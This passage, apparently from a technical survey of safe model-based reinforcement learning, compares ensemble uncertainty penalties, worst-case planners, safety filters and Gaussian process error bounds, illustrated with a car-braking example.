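They also tested disagreement as the penalty, measured as the largest distance between a member's mean and the average. On two standard simulated robot tasks, the two penalties gave nearly equal returns (6,406 for learned noise and 6,449 for disagreement on one, 1,916 and 1,924 on the other). On two tasks that required movements absent from the data, learned noise did better, with 4,017 against 3,577 and 2,531 against 2,256, but those gaps are smaller than the standard deviation across the six runs with disagreement. Removing the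 penalty sharply reduced returns on both of these tasks. For reward, then, having some penalty mattered much more than which one was used. Constraints leave less room for error, because a penalty that is too small in a few states may hardly change the average return and still permit a crash.

For images, CAP does use disagreement. Its model is a single network that compresses each image into a hidden state, so Ma and colleagues train a separate ensemble to predict the next hidden state. The penalty is the variance of the members' predictions, multiplied by 10,000 (100,000 in their list of settings) to bring it to a similar scale to the penalty for state vectors, though this factor isn't part of the theory.

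For costs that are either 0 or 1, such as a skid, the cost network outputs a logit, the logarithm of the odds that a step is unsafe. The planner counts the step as unsafe if the logit plus u is above zero. With u = 2, it counts any step with a predicted probability of harm above 12% as unsafe. This is a sensible way to be cautious, but it isn't the additive penalty used in the theorem.

### The common penalties compared

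Most of the alternatives come from offline reinforcement learning. Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021) compared them in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Four are easy to calculate for the car's stopping distance. The table assumes that several hundred hard stops reduce the spread to 3 centimetres and leave the learned noise at 15 centimetres.

| Penalty u | Uncertainty it measures | After a few gentle stops | After several hundred hard stops |
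|---|---|---|---|
| Largest learned noise of any member | Aleatoric | 0.15 m | 0.15 m |
| Largest difference between two members' means | Epistemic | 3.34 m | 0.09 m |
| Spread (standard deviation of the means) | Epistemic | 1.09 m | 0.03 m |
| Total standard deviation of the mixture | Both | 1.10 m | 0.15 m |

*MOReL* (2020), another offline method, measures disagreement as the largest difference between two ensemble members' mean predictions. When disagreement exceeds a threshold, MOReL treats the state and action as unknown and ends the rollout with a large negative reward. MOPO instead subtracts a gradual penalty. Yu and colleagues, who developed MOPO, prefer this because it lets the policy take a few risky steps and return to familiar states.

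*Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) penalises the ensemble's spread when training policies for real robots. Singh (2026) reports in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* that the method's released code also computes the learned noise but never uses it in the penalty.

Once the lemma has been applied, u should include only model error. The simulated rollouts already contain the aleatoric noise, so including it in the penalty counts it twice. This is conservative, but the penalty then never disappears, however much data the agent collects. Lu and colleagues nevertheless thought offline methods used the total standard deviation too little, and Kim and colleagues' vehicle uses total uncertainty to avoid danger.

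Two more penalties compare whole distributions. One samples a next state from one member, evaluates its log-likelihood under every member, and takes the variance. The other, which Pan and colleagues used to select predictions, uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how different two distributions are, to compare one random member with the rest combined. Both respond mainly to disagreement between members relative to the learned noise. If the members' means are far apart and the standard deviation of their noise halves, the variance of the log-likelihoods rises about sixteenfold, although the predicted states are no further apart. In tests by Lu and colleagues, these two penalties were the weakest at tracking model error.

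These measures are easy to confuse because they all come from the same ensemble. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the penalty in MOPO-style methods as typically ensemble disagreement, but MOPO's own formula contains only learned noise. In *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful*, Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2026) separate the two and stop a rollout when the epistemic part passes a threshold. Stopping isn't enough for safety, because a rollout that ends early adds no further cost and would look safer than it is. Their safe exploration methods therefore count leaving the well-known region as a failure.

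### One scale for the whole penalty

None of these substitutes is a bound on D, and they aren't even in the same units. CAP therefore multiplies u by an adjustable scale κ, which takes the place of γβ. The planner maximises reward subject to

Ĵ_c(π) + κ Ê[u(s_0, a_0) + γu(s_1, a_1) + …] ≤ d.

κ is hard to set by hand. If it is too small, unsafe plans pass, and if it is too large, the agent hardly explores. *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) shows the same trade-off with a reward penalty on a simulated four-legged robot, where a larger weight kept the policy out of uncertain states but lowered its reward in the model. A good value for one problem also doesn't carry over to the next. Lu and colleagues searched automatically for the best settings on 12 datasets and found that, for the total standard deviation alone, the best weight ranged from 0.99 on one dataset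 to 37 on another.

CAP adjusts κ from experience. After each episode it compares the measured cost with the budget and sets

κ ← κ + α(J_c − d),

where α is a learning rate. An episode above budget makes the next plan more cautious, and one below budget relaxes it. J_c is an expectation, but on the larger tasks CAP estimates it from a single episode, so chance moves κ too. A further rule keeps κ from going below zero. In the grid, the first value comes from a search that starts at 10 and halves κ until some policy passes the test.

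A small example shows how the rule works. Let the budget be 10, α be 0.1 and κ start at 0.5. Suppose every candidate policy has a total u of 8, and the model underestimates every policy's cost by 10. Nobody knows either fact about the model. The planner spends whatever the penalty leaves of the budget:

| Episode | κ | Penalty | Predicted cost | True cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 4.00 | 6.00 | 16.00 |
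| 2 | 1.10 | 8.80 | 1.20 | 11.20 |
| 3 | 1.22 | 9.76 | 0.24 | 10.24 |

κ approaches 1.25, at which the penalty exactly cancels the model's error. With α = 0.2, κ would jump to 1.7 after the first episode. The penalty alone would then be 13.6, and no policy could pass.

CAP's planner for continuous tasks acts even when no plan's pessimistic cost is within budget. For state vectors, it samples 500 sequences of 30 actions and keeps the 50 with the highest reward among those within budget. If fewer than 50 are within budget, it keeps the 50 with the lowest pessimistic cost. It then samples new sequences similar to those it kept, and after five rounds it uses the average of the kept sequences. The code in OmniSafe (2023), a library of safe reinforcement learning algorithms, also scales the pessimistic cost of a plan's few steps up to an episode of 1,000 steps before comparing it with the budget,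 which assumes that the rest of the episode will be like those steps.

### Learning from violations

One weakness of this rule is that κ rises only after the cost has exceeded the limit. All three episodes in the example exceed it, the first by the most. *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a similar problem with most penalty methods, which react to violations and give the policy no incentive to stay well below the limit beforehand. CAP is somewhat better because its penalty applies from the first episode. But if the initial κ is too small, it is corrected only after the agent has caused harm.

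The rule can also overshoot. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) studies the same update applied to a Lagrange multiplier, the weight on cost in an objective that combines reward and cost. (OmniSafe implements κ as a Lagrange multiplier.) In control theory this is integral control, since the multiplier is a running sum of past excesses. The multiplier keeps growing until the cost is back under the limit and then takes time to come down, so the cost tends to oscillate around the limit. Stooke and colleagues reduced the oscillation by adding a term proportional to the current excess and another that responds to how fast the cost is rising. Ma and colleagues call their rule proportional-integral control, but the update in their paper has only the integral part.

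The reply to the objection is that feedback corrects a wrong scale without anyone having to know that it is wrong, or why. In the example, it doesn't matter whether the model underestimates cost by 10 or by 3, or whether u is in metres or has an arbitrary factor of 10,000 in it. And the total harm has a limit. Adding up the updates over N episodes gives

average cost ≤ d + (κ_{N+1} − κ_1)/(αN).

If κ stays bounded, the average cost can exceed the budget only by an amount that shrinks like 1/N. In the example, κ rises by 0.75 in total, so the excesses over all of training add up to 0.75/0.1 = 7.5, and 6 of that comes from the first episode.

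Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023) prove a theorem of this kind in *Conformal Decision Theory*, for losses between 0 and 1 and a control variable whose sign is the reverse of κ's. They assume nothing about the accuracy of the model or the distribution of the data, but they need a setting cautious enough to bring the average loss down to the target within a fixed number of steps, and they note that in general such a setting may not exist. In their simulation of a robot crossing a busy area, which used foot-traffic data, the robot collided with people when the learning rate, which sets the speed of adjustment, was too close to zero.

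The feedback argument supports the κ rule well where single violations are tolerable, such as a robot sometimes running faster than its joints should bear. The support is weak where one violation is a serious accident, because the argument guarantees an average over episodes, whereas CAP's own theorem covers every episode. The theorem also requires u to be large enough at all times, while the feedback argument requires that a large enough κ exists.

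Such a κ may not exist if u doesn't correctly indicate where the model is unreliable. Suppose the penalty is the same on wet and dry roads, although the model is accurate only on dry ones. A κ large enough for wet roads would stop the car from making progress on dry ones, so the rule won't keep κ that high. With a budget of 0.3 collisions per episode and α = 0.1, each dry episode without a collision lowers κ by 0.03. Starting from 1.25, κ reaches zero after 42 such episodes, and if the 43rd is the first wet one, the car drives it with no penalty. A budget of zero prevents this decline because costs are never negative, so κ can't fall, but it still rises only after a collision.

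Wendl and colleagues avoid this dependence on violations by deriving the scale of their cost penalty from theory, but to do so they have to assume that the model's error bounds hold everywhere.

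## Requiring safety under every member, or falling back on a safe policy

A cost penalty reduces the ensemble's disagreement to one number, which κ must then scale correctly. The planner can avoid the need for κ by simulating a plan under each member separately and rejecting it if any member predicts harm. In the car example, the member with the lowest friction, 0.66, predicts a stopping distance of 30.9 metres, so the planner rejects the plan that brakes 30 metres before the obstacle.

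### The worst member at each step

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Constrained Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Robust Cross-Entropy Method*, built a planner on this idea. It uses four or five networks that predict the next state and one classifier that labels a state as safe (cost 0) or unsafe (cost 1). Given a sequence of actions, each member b produces its own rollout. The planner averages the reward over the members, but for the cost it takes the worst member at every step:

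cost of a plan = Σ ω^t · max_b c(s^b_{t+1}).

The discount ω is 0.4, so harm counts much less the later it comes. The search works much like CAP's, with up to about eight rounds that each draw 500 sequences of eight actions from a Gaussian distribution. In each round, the planner discards every sequence in which any member predicts an unsafe step. It fits the next Gaussian to the 12 remaining sequences with the highest reward, or to all of them if fewer than 12 remain. If none remain, it uses the 12 sequences with the lowest cost.

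Discarding unsafe sequences matters most near an obstacle, where few are safe. If only 4 of the 500 are safe, a planner that just subtracts a penalty for harm from the reward would still keep 12 sequences, at least 8 of them unsafe, and its next Gaussian would centre on unsafe actions. Liu and colleagues would instead fit the Gaussian to the 4 safe sequences.

When no sequence is safe, the agent acts anyway. With ω = 0.4, harm at the first step counts for more than harm at all seven later steps combined (1 against 0.67), so the planner postpones harm. This helps only if a later search finds a safe sequence. Short plans make it more likely that the agent will reach a state with no safe sequence. At 20 metres per second and ten steps a second, eight steps cover 16 metres, about half the car's stopping distance, so the planner would not predict a collision until the car could no longer avoid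 it. The same classifier also labels every member's rollout, so if it mistakes an unsafe state for a safe one, all five rollouts can pass.

### The worst dynamics in the plausible set

*Constrained Policy Optimization via Bayesian World Models* (As et al., 2022) criticises the robust cross-entropy method for this short-sightedness. Its algorithm, LAMBDA, trains a policy in advance and uses critics, which are networks that estimate the total future reward or cost from a given state. LAMBDA also aims at a stricter test than five ensemble members can provide.

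The data usually leave many more dynamics open than the ones the members have learned. The plausible set contains every function f whose prediction lies within β standard deviations of the model's mean, for each coordinate of the state and at every state and action. The stricter test requires

max over plausible f of J_c(π, f) ≤ d.

With five members and β = 2, the plausible set contains all five, because none of five numbers can lie more than two standard deviations from their mean. It also contains dynamics worse than any member's. In the car example, the set includes a friction of 0.64, so the car must start braking at least 31.9 metres from the obstacle. A planner that checked only the five members would accept braking at 31 metres, and on the real road, where friction is 0.65, the car would hit the obstacle at about 2 metres per second.

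Nobody can compute this maximum exactly for a realistic robot, because the worst f may err in different directions in different states. For the running robot with 17 coordinates, testing only the two ends of each interval would require 131,072 combinations at every step, and the worst choice at one step depends on the choices at later ones.

LAMBDA replaces the maximum with a few samples:

1. Draw several models from an approximate posterior over the network's weights (five in the paper's illustration).
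2. Simulate the current policy under each model from the same starting state.
3. Estimate the total reward and the total cost under each, with the help of the critics.
4. Take the largest cost estimate for the constraint and the largest reward estimate for the objective.
5. Adjust the policy to raise that reward, with a Lagrange multiplier on the cost.

Using the largest reward is deliberately optimistic and leads the agent to try behaviour that might earn a high reward. LAMBDA draws its samples using SWAG, which fits a Gaussian to the weights a single network passes through late in training, instead of using a deep ensemble. It learns from camera images, which takes a large model, and several copies would need too much memory and computation. SWAG's samples stay near one mode of the posterior, unlike separately trained networks. Even with perfect samples, the largest of five costs is usually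 below the maximum over the whole set.

As, Sukhija and colleagues (2024), in *ActSafe*, add a theory of how an agent can safely move beyond what it already knows. ActSafe starts from a set of policies known to be safe. Let P_n(π′) be the largest cost of policy π′ under any dynamics still plausible after episode n. A new policy π joins the safe set if some π′ already in it satisfies

P_n(π′) + D(π, π′) ≤ d,

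where D bounds how much the cost can change when π replaces π′. In a first stage of fixed length, ActSafe ignores the task and runs whichever safe policy should pass through the most uncertain states. The new data shrink the plausible set, P_n falls, and more policies qualify. In the second stage it maximises reward within the enlarged set. Without the first stage, the agent might never gather the data needed to show that the best policy is safe.

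D is extremely conservative because it includes a term that multiplies the maximum cost per step by T², the square of the episode length, and by the shift in the next state relative to the noise. Suppose an episode has 100 steps, the maximum cost is 1 per step and the budget is 10. Then, even if the old policy has no cost, a new policy can join only if its actions shift the next state by less than a thousandth of the noise's standard deviation, on average over the episode.

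In practice ActSafe also samples. According to Vignola and colleagues, its experiments with Gaussian processes, another kind of model, used 30 samples and drew each transition independently, as in TS1. Because TS1 understates the effect of a persistent unknown such as friction, even the worst of 30 such rollouts is likely to be much milder than a rollout on a road with a friction of 0.64 throughout. Vignola and colleagues argue that the approximations in LAMBDA and ActSafe lose the guarantees of the exact problem.

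### A separate constraint for every sampled model

Their own algorithm, Sampling-Based Safe RL (SBSRL), gives up the search for the worst case and proves a guarantee for the samples themselves. The proof uses Gaussian processes. SBSRL works in these steps:

1. Draw M dynamics functions f¹, …, f^M before learning starts.
2. In each episode, clip every function to the current error bounds, so that it respects the data so far.
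3. Choose the policy with the highest reward under the mean prediction, subject to J_c(π, f^m) ≤ d − Δ for every m, and subject to a minimum total uncertainty along its path.
4. Run it, add the data and repeat. When no safe policy is uncertain enough to teach the model much more, stop and return the most rewarding safe one.

The argument for safety is short. Suppose one of the M functions predicts every coordinate to within ζ of the truth, at every state and action. The policy's cost under that function then differs from its true cost by at most

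Δ = ζ √n T² C_max / σ,

where n is the number of coordinates, C_max the largest cost per step and σ the standard deviation of the noise. The policy costs at most d − Δ under all M functions, including the accurate one, so its true cost is at most d. Nobody has to know which function is the accurate one.

The tightened budget d − Δ allows little error in the model. For 4 coordinates, 100 steps and a maximum cost of 1, Δ = 20,000 ζ/σ. Tightening a budget of 10 by only 1 therefore requires ζ to be at most a 20,000th of the noise σ. If the noise in a car's speed is 1 centimetre per second, one of the functions has to be right to within half a micrometre per second. A looser ζ needs fewer samples but a larger Δ, and once Δ reaches d, no policy with a positive cost can meet the tightened budget. In experiments with Gaussian processes, Vignola and colleagues used 30 samples and found that a smaller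 tightening than ActSafe's was enough. To reduce computation time, their main runs also drew transitions as in TS1, which the proof does not cover.

The deep version replaces the sampled functions with five ensemble members, each of which simulates the policy. The cost critic takes the member's number m as an extra input, so Q_c(s, a, m) estimates the future cost under that member alone. Suppose four members predict an expected cost of 0.1 and the fifth predicts 1. A critic without the extra input would learn the average, 0.28, and the policy would satisfy a budget of 0.3. With the extra input, the policy violates the constraint for the fifth member. For their real race car, Vignola and colleagues first trained the ensemble and the critics on 25,000 transitions collected by a safe but slow policy.

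They call this version an empirical heuristic, since nothing ensures that one of the five networks is close to the truth. The condition is also demanding because the same member must be close everywhere. On a route that is half dry and half wet, for example, a policy might have a true expected cost of 0.25 on each half. One member is right about the dry half but predicts only 0.02 for the wet half, and another makes the opposite mistake. Each predicts a total of 0.27, within a budget of 0.3, while the true cost is 0.5. Taking the worst member at each step, as Liu and colleagues do, would give 0.5 and reject the policy. The plausible set would reject it too, because it contains dynamics that follow one member on dry roads and the other on wet ones.

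### Switching to a safe policy in time

The algorithms of Vignola and colleagues and their predecessors search for a policy that is safe from start to finish. SOOPER, the algorithm of Wendl and colleagues, allows the learned policy to be unsafe and checks at every step whether the agent can still safely hand control to a reserve policy. It needs a reserve policy known to be safe and a pessimistic estimate Q(s, a) of the future cost of taking action a in state s and following the reserve policy afterwards. To compute Q, SOOPER simulates the ensemble's mean prediction and adds λ times the size of the ensemble's spread to the cost of each step.

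At step t, let C_t be the discounted cost so far. The learned policy proposes an action a_t, and the agent computes

Φ = C_t + γ^t Q(s_t, a_t).

If Φ is below d, it executes a_t. Otherwise the reserve policy chooses the action.

Suppose d = 10, γ = 0.99, and the agent has incurred a discounted cost of 4.00 by step 20. The proposed action has Q = 6.8. Since 0.99²⁰ is 0.818, Φ = 4.00 + 0.818 × 6.8 = 9.56, and the agent executes the action. The action incurs a cost of 0.5, which raises the discounted total to 4.41. At step 21 the learned policy proposes a faster move into a less familiar area, with Q = 7.2, of which 3.2 is predicted cost and 4.0 is the penalty for model error. This gives Φ = 4.41 + 0.810 × 7.2 = 10.24, so the reserve policy takes over.

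If the spread had been half as large, the penalty would have been 2.0 and Φ only 8.62, so the learned policy would have stayed in control.

The rule works because a passed test means that the agent can take the proposed action, switch to the reserve policy at the next step and still expect to stay within budget, as it could at step 20. This holds only if Q is at least as high as the true expected cost, even in states that the reserve policy would never have entered by itself. Wendl and colleagues also assume that the reserve policy incurs no more cost, from any state, than the best policy that meets the constraint. For the car, a reserve policy that brakes fully prevents a collision only if it takes over at least 31.4 metres before the obstacle. An ensemble whose lowest friction estimate is 0.67 would delay the switch until 30.4 metres, when no policy can prevent the collision.

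In the proof, λ is C̄ · γ/(1 − γ) · (1 + √n)β/σ, where C̄ is at least the maximum cost per step. With γ = 0.99, four coordinates, β = 2 and C̄ = 1, λ is 594/σ. A constant spread of 1% of the noise would then add 594 to Q, although the true discounted cost can never exceed 100, and the reserve policy would keep control permanently. A smaller λ makes the agent useful, but the proof no longer applies.

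SOOPER trains its learned policy in simulation, where a run ends as soon as the real agent would switch to the reserve policy. The learned policy then receives a low estimate of the reward that the reserve policy would still collect. It therefore learns to avoid the switch whenever it can do better by itself, and the training needs no Lagrange multiplier. The reserve policy must be obtained separately. Wendl and colleagues trained it in a simulator based on known physics for a real race car, and on 2 million recorded transitions for a simulated navigation task.

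### Staying where the members agree

A planner can also use disagreement to decide where the model is accurate enough to use. In *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) call a state-action pair "certain" if the epistemic uncertainty in the next state, measured as entropy, is below a threshold. Their method, Dyna-SAuR, trains a safety filter to keep the agent in states that are both safe and certain. In each state, the filter forbids part of the action range. If the control policy proposes a forbidden action, the agent executes the nearest allowed one.

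The filter learns entirely inside an ensemble of seven networks. It receives a reward of 1 for each step in the safe and certain region, and a simulated run that leaves the region ends with a reward of −100. Because early interventions can prevent this penalty, the filter learns to act before the danger is immediate. For example, a car moving at 20 metres per second towards an obstacle 25 metres away can no longer brake in time. The agent then collects data with the filter on, retrains the ensemble, and trains a new filter that can allow more actions because the certain region has grown.

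This method has two weak points besides the ensemble. Training of the filter stops when the average length of simulated runs stops increasing, even if the runs are still too short to be safe. The filter is also designed to always allow some actions, even in a state where every action leads to a failure.

Eisele and colleagues used a simulated cart with a pole to check whether predictions are accurate in the region labeled "certain". They took the first five models of one training run and compared predictions with the simulator on two grids of 81 by 81 states, with 32 actions in each state. Every tested state-action pair inside the certain region had a one-step error below 0.01, and the model was also accurate well beyond that region. This is good evidence for a system with four coordinates, but they didn't repeat the check on their walking robot, which has 17 coordinates and keeps making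 and breaking contact with the ground.

Another filter solves an optimisation problem at every step. Gronauer, Haider and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with Ensemble Model Predictive Safety Certification*, use five networks and proceed as follows:

1. The learned policy proposes an action.
2. A solver looks for a short plan whose first action is as close as possible to the proposed one. Under every member, the predicted states must stay within the limits and end in a region where a simple backup controller can keep the system safe.
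3. If such a plan exists, the agent executes its first action. If not, it continues with the last plan that passed.

Each member predicts a tube, a chain of ellipsoids around its predicted path. The width of a tube comes from the learned noise, and disagreement between members matters only because all five tubes must be safe. The ellipsoids extend one standard deviation in each direction, which for one coordinate with Gaussian noise covers about 68% of outcomes at a single step. The safety argument assumes that the real states lie inside some member's tube, or at least between the tubes, which Gronauer and colleagues call a very strong assumption. Lying between the tubes is enough because the limits form a convex region, so any point between two safe points is also safe.

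The solver's failure rate was usually at most 2% of steps, but it reached about 39% in the worst case, a robot arm with two joints. If the solver fails for as many consecutive steps as there are in a plan, the method replaces the hard limits with penalties. The safe region at the end of each plan is also an estimate. It is the smallest convex region containing the earlier states in which the solver succeeded, so it can include states that the system never visited.

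### What each rule needs from the ensemble

The rules differ most clearly when the spread is too small. The table shows the braking distance each rule would require in the car example if training had halved the gap between each member's friction value and the mean of 0.70. The real car needs 31.4 metres.

| Rule | Original members | Spread halved |
|---|---|---|
| Safe under every member | 30.9 m | 30.0 m |
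| Safe under the plausible set, β = 2 | 31.9 m | 30.4 m |
| Safe under the plausible set, β = 4 | 35.2 m | 31.9 m |

ActSafe and SOOPER need the ensemble's spread to have the correct scale. If the spread is too small by the same factor everywhere, a larger β or λ corrects it, provided someone detects the error. Checking each member has no such multiplier, though one could tighten the budget as SBSRL does. This approach needs a member that is close to the truth or errs on the side of caution. In Liu and colleagues' method, a member that gives false alarms about crashes is as useful as an accurate one, as long as it also predicts every real crash.

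Dyna-SAuR comes closest to needing only a correct ranking of situations by uncertainty. It sets its threshold from the current model's uncertainty on its own training data, so halving the ensemble's spread everywhere would also lower the threshold and leave the region it treats as certain much the same. But the members must still disagree more on an unfamiliar wet road than on the familiar dry one, and the model must be accurate wherever its uncertainty is below the threshold. None of these rules protects the car if the members all make the same wrong prediction on the wet road.

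Correct ranking is the weakest of these requirements, but Dyna-SAuR needs a lot of data to meet it. Before training its first filter, it needed 30,000 transitions for the cart and 4 million for the walking robot, collected without any safety constraint. Gronauer and colleagues needed 8,000 per task, collected with a safe controller. Each Dyna-SAuR training run for the walking robot also took about 24 hours on a graphics processor.

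The other methods differ in when they do their computation. With five members, the search used by Liu and colleagues can require 160,000 predictions to choose a single action. SBSRL and SOOPER do most of their computation during training, so both can drive a race car that needs 60 decisions per second. The method of Gronauer and colleagues needs the most computation at run time. Its solver's computation grows with the cube of the plan's length and the square of the number of neurons per layer, so they limited their networks to 20 neurons per layer. Such small networks may fit complicated dynamics poorly, and the safety argument depends on their accuracy.

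Adding members affects caution differently under the two main rules, because the spread settles towards a fixed value while the worst prediction can only stay the same or get worse. In SBSRL's test on the cart, larger ensembles stayed further below the budget and earned slightly less reward. Gronauer and colleagues warn that a single member whose predictions differ from the rest restricts the agent unnecessarily. Removing that member would restore the reward, but nobody can tell before a crash whether it alone was right.

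## What Gaussian process bounds guarantee and ensembles do not

ActSafe, SOOPER and SBSRL all come with proofs that the agent stays within its budget in every training episode. The proofs require an error bound that the true dynamics never exceed. Such a bound usually comes from Gaussian process regression, a method of learning functions from data that is much easier to analyse than a neural network. On the real race car, however, SOOPER and SBSRL use ensembles.

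### Gaussian process regression

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, under which the values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. Specifying one takes a mean function, often zero, and a kernel k(x, x′), which is the covariance between the function's values at x and x′. A common choice is the squared exponential kernel

k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖²/(2ℓ²)).

The length-scale ℓ sets how quickly the function can change. The function has nearly the same value at inputs much closer together than ℓ, and its values at inputs several length-scales apart are almost independent.

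Suppose the agent has N measurements y_i = f(x_i) + noise, where the noise has variance λ. Let K be the matrix of kernel values between the measured inputs, and k(x) the vector of kernel values between x and each of them. With a zero mean function, Bayes' rule gives a Gaussian posterior at every x, with mean and variance

μ_N(x) = k(x)ᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹y,

σ_N²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹k(x).

For a dynamics model, x is a state-action pair, and each coordinate of the next state gets its own process.

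After a single measurement with λ = 0.01, the standard deviation falls from 1 to 0.10 at the measured input. One length-scale away it is 0.80, and three length-scales away it is back to 1.00. A Gaussian process with this kernel therefore always becomes uncertain far from its data. But the variance formula doesn't contain y, so σ_N depends on where the agent has measured and not on what it found. If a car takes twice the predicted distance to stop, μ_N changes, but σ_N is the same as if the stop had gone as predicted. The reliability of σ_N therefore depends on how well the kernel suits the function being modeled.

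### A bound that holds at every input

The posterior describes a function drawn at random from the process. A safety proof concerns one fixed road, where only the measurement noise is random. Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017), in *On Kernelized Multi-armed Bandits*, proved a bound for this case. With probability at least 1 − δ,

|f(x) − μ_n(x)| ≤ β_n σ_n(x) for every input x and every episode n,

where β_n = B + √(2(γ_n + 1 + ln(1/δ))).

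Here μ_n and σ_n use all the data available at episode n. The original theorem also multiplies the square root by a constant R for the size of the noise. Vignola and colleagues can leave R out because they set λ to the true noise variance. They also replace 1/δ with the number of state coordinates divided by δ, so that the bound holds for all coordinates at once.

The two parts of β_n correspond to two sources of error. Even without noise, the mean can be wrong between measurements, and this error is at most Bσ_n(x). Noise in the data adds an error of at most the square-root term times σ_n(x). Both bounds depend on the input x only through σ_n(x), so a single limit on the accumulated noise covers infinitely many inputs at once. The proof also allows the agent to choose each measurement based on earlier ones, as a learning agent does.

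B is a known upper limit on the norm of f in the kernel's reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), a set of functions built from the kernel. The norm measures how large and how rough a function is relative to the kernel. With the squared exponential kernel, if the norm is at most B, f stays between −B and B, and its values at inputs one length-scale apart differ by at most 0.89B.

The information gain γ_n is the most information about f that the agent could have obtained from the number of measurements it has taken so far. For N measurements, it is the maximum of ½ ln det(I + K/λ) over all choices of N inputs.

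Both quantities are easy to calculate when the car's friction is the only unknown. Let the prior mean be 0.70 and the prior standard deviation 0.05, and let each hard stop give a reading with a standard error of 0.06. The norm is then the distance of the true friction from 0.70 in units of 0.05, so B = 2 means assuming that friction lies between 0.60 and 0.80. The information gain is ½ ln(1 + N × 0.05²/0.06²). With δ = 5%:

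| Hard stops | γ | β | σ | Error bound βσ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.66 | 5.05 | 0.0257 | 0.130 |
| 40 | 1.68 | 5.37 | 0.0093 | 0.050 |
| 400 | 2.82 | 5.69 | 0.0030 | 0.017 |

After four stops, the bound is wider than the 0.10 that B implies without any data. After 400 stops, it is narrow enough to be useful. If the estimate is 0.65, the planner must allow for a value as low as 0.633 and brake 32.2 metres before the obstacle, less than a metre earlier than necessary. An older formula, which Chowdhury and Gopalan quote for comparison, would give a multiplier of about 780 instead of 5.69.

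At δ = 5%, the theorem's multiplier is always larger than the β = 2 of the earlier car examples, because the square root alone is at least 2.83, even if B and γ are both zero. β = 2 may still be right, but it needs a justification other than this theorem.

The bound becomes much looser with many unknowns. Suppose a robot has recorded 1,000 transitions so far apart, relative to the length-scale, that none of them is informative about the others. With λ = 0.01, γ is about 2,300 and β about 70, while σ is still close to 1 almost everywhere. For the squared exponential kernel, γ grows at most in proportion to (ln N)^(D+1), where D is the number of input coordinates. This growth is slow for a pendulum, but for a robot with 17 state coordinates the formula gives no useful limit on γ at realistic values of N.

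### From the bound to safety in every episode

Let F_n be the plausible set in episode n, built from μ_n, σ_n and β_n. The argument for safety then takes four steps:

1. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true dynamics f* lie in F_n in every episode n.
2. In each episode, the agent runs only a policy π_n whose expected cost is at most d under every f in F_n.
3. Since f* is one of these functions, J_c(π_n, f*) ≤ d.
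4. Step 1 covers all episodes together, so with probability at least 1 − δ the agent never runs a policy that exceeds the budget.

A bound that covers all episodes together gives a much stronger guarantee than one that covers each episode separately. If a bound held with 95% probability in each of 100 independent episodes, it would hold in all of them with a probability of only 0.6%. Unlike CAP's proof, Chowdhury and Gopalan's theorem does not require dividing δ among the episodes.

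The agent also needs a safe policy to start with, so Vignola and colleagues assume that at least one policy is safe under all the dynamics that B allows before any data arrive. In the friction example with B = 2, such a policy must start braking at least 34.0 metres before the obstacle. With B = 4, it must allow for a friction of 0.50 and start braking at least 40.8 metres before. If the car first detects the obstacle from 35 metres away, the more cautious choice of B = 4 leaves it with no safe policy at that speed.

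SOOPER's proof by Wendl and colleagues also starts from step 1, but uses its cost penalty instead of a search over F_n.

### Replacing the process with an ensemble

A deep ensemble also provides a mean and a standard deviation, so it can be substituted into every formula above. The planner runs as before, but the proof of step 1 no longer applies.

In a Gaussian process, the same kernel determines σ_n(x) and limits how far f(x) can be from μ_n(x), so the error is at most a multiple of σ_n(x). The spread of five trained networks has no such connection to their error. Suppose that at some speed the networks predict a friction of 0.70 with a spread of 0.001, and the true value is 0.65. Covering this error would require a β of at least 50. If all five networks predict the same wrong value, no β is large enough. A Gaussian process fitted to noiseless data can also have σ_n(x) = 0, but only where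 the data and the kernel leave a single possible value for f(x).

The theorem could apply to an infinite ensemble of infinitely wide networks, which, with the correction by He and colleagues, has the mean and standard deviation of a Gaussian process posterior. Someone would still have to supply a B for the corresponding kernel, and an ensemble of five ordinary networks is far from this limit.

Wendl and colleagues address this gap by defining a model as well-calibrated if *some* β_n makes the bound hold everywhere. They list ensembles among the possible models, and their safety theorem assumes a well-calibrated model. The theorem therefore holds for ensembles that satisfy this assumption, but the paper does not show that theirs do. Wendl and colleagues report that the ensemble's spread, which replaces σ_n in the implementation, gave reliable uncertainty estimates in practice.

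They support this partly by varying the penalty weight in a simulated cart-pole task. With larger weights, the agent consistently met the constraint and lost little reward. This is decent evidence that the method tolerates a range of settings, but weak evidence of calibration, because a policy can meet the constraint even when the error bounds fail in states it never visits or in a harmless direction.

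Vignola and colleagues state more explicitly that their heuristic deep version does not inherit the Gaussian process theorems. For Gaussian processes, a lemma gives how many samples make it likely that at least one is accurate, but they have no such lemma for networks. Their Gaussian process experiments also depart from the theory, though less. They apply a fixed penalty when the planner exceeds the budget instead of enforcing the budget as a hard limit, and they tuned the required amount of exploration by hand.

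### Coverage on average and coverage everywhere

Counting how many held-out transitions fall inside the predicted intervals cannot replace the missing theorem, because it measures something different from what the proof needs.

The first is noise, which can hide the model error that the constraint was supposed to allow for. Suppose the car's model predicts a mean stopping distance that is 5 centimetres wrong, with a spread of 1 centimetre and a correct learned noise of 15 centimetres. The usual 95% interval, based on the total standard deviation, contains about 94% of the real stops, and a tester with 1,000 stops could easily attribute the difference to chance. But with β = 2 the error bound is only 2 centimetres, so the true mean is outside it.

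An episode of 100 steps with 17 state coordinates involves 1,700 predictions. If each interval contains the true value 99.9% of the time and misses are independent, the probability of an episode without a miss is 18%. One miss need not cause a constraint violation, but the proof no longer applies once the true dynamics have left the plausible set.

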